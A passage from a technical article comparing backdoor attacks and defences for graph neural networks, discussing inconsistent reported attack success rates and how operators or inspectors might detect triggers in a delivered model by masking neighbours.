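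Results for other baselines vary just as much. Against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, Prune left an ASR of 0.2% in the CoGBD paper and about 90% in the other two. Each team tuned the attacks and defences itself, and its own method came out best on average. Neither 2026 paper includes results for the other's method, so their headline figures don't show which method is better.

### Without the training graph

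RIGBD, CoGBD and PRAETORIAN rank the nodes of the poisoned training graph, so someone who receives only a finished model can't use them as published.

The influence argument could still help the model's operator, because a trigger in an incoming graph also has to influence its victim node. The operator could hide each of a node's neighbours in turn and record how much the prediction changes, or drop edges at random as RIGBD does. Both checks could use the delivered model and would need only some clean data to measure how much predictions normally vary.

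The internal score is harder to transfer because PRAETORIAN's autoencoder can learn what a trigger looks like only when the graph contains many similar triggers. The training graph does, but an incoming graph may contain only one. Without the internal score, the operator would have only the external score, which missed UGBA and DPGBA on OGB-arxiv.

A possible substitute is hiding several neighbours at once. In these attacks, a three-node trigger reaches the victim through at most three of its direct neighbours. A node with 14 neighbours has 469 groups of one to three neighbours, and hiding the right group would cut off the trigger completely. Hiding three neighbours can also change a clean node's prediction, especially if the node has only four, so the threshold would have to depend on the number of neighbours. None of the three papers tests this method, which would not detect SPEAR because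 its trigger is in the victim itself.

When an inspector has to judge a model before use, there is no trigger to hide, so the inspector can use the influence argument only to decide what to search for: a few added nodes that change predictions wherever they are attached. This is again a shortcut search, and the one Xi and colleagues ran on the Bitcoin network missed one of the two universal triggers. Such a search could also cause false alarms, since DPGBA's triggers changed many predictions in a Cora model that had never been trained on them.
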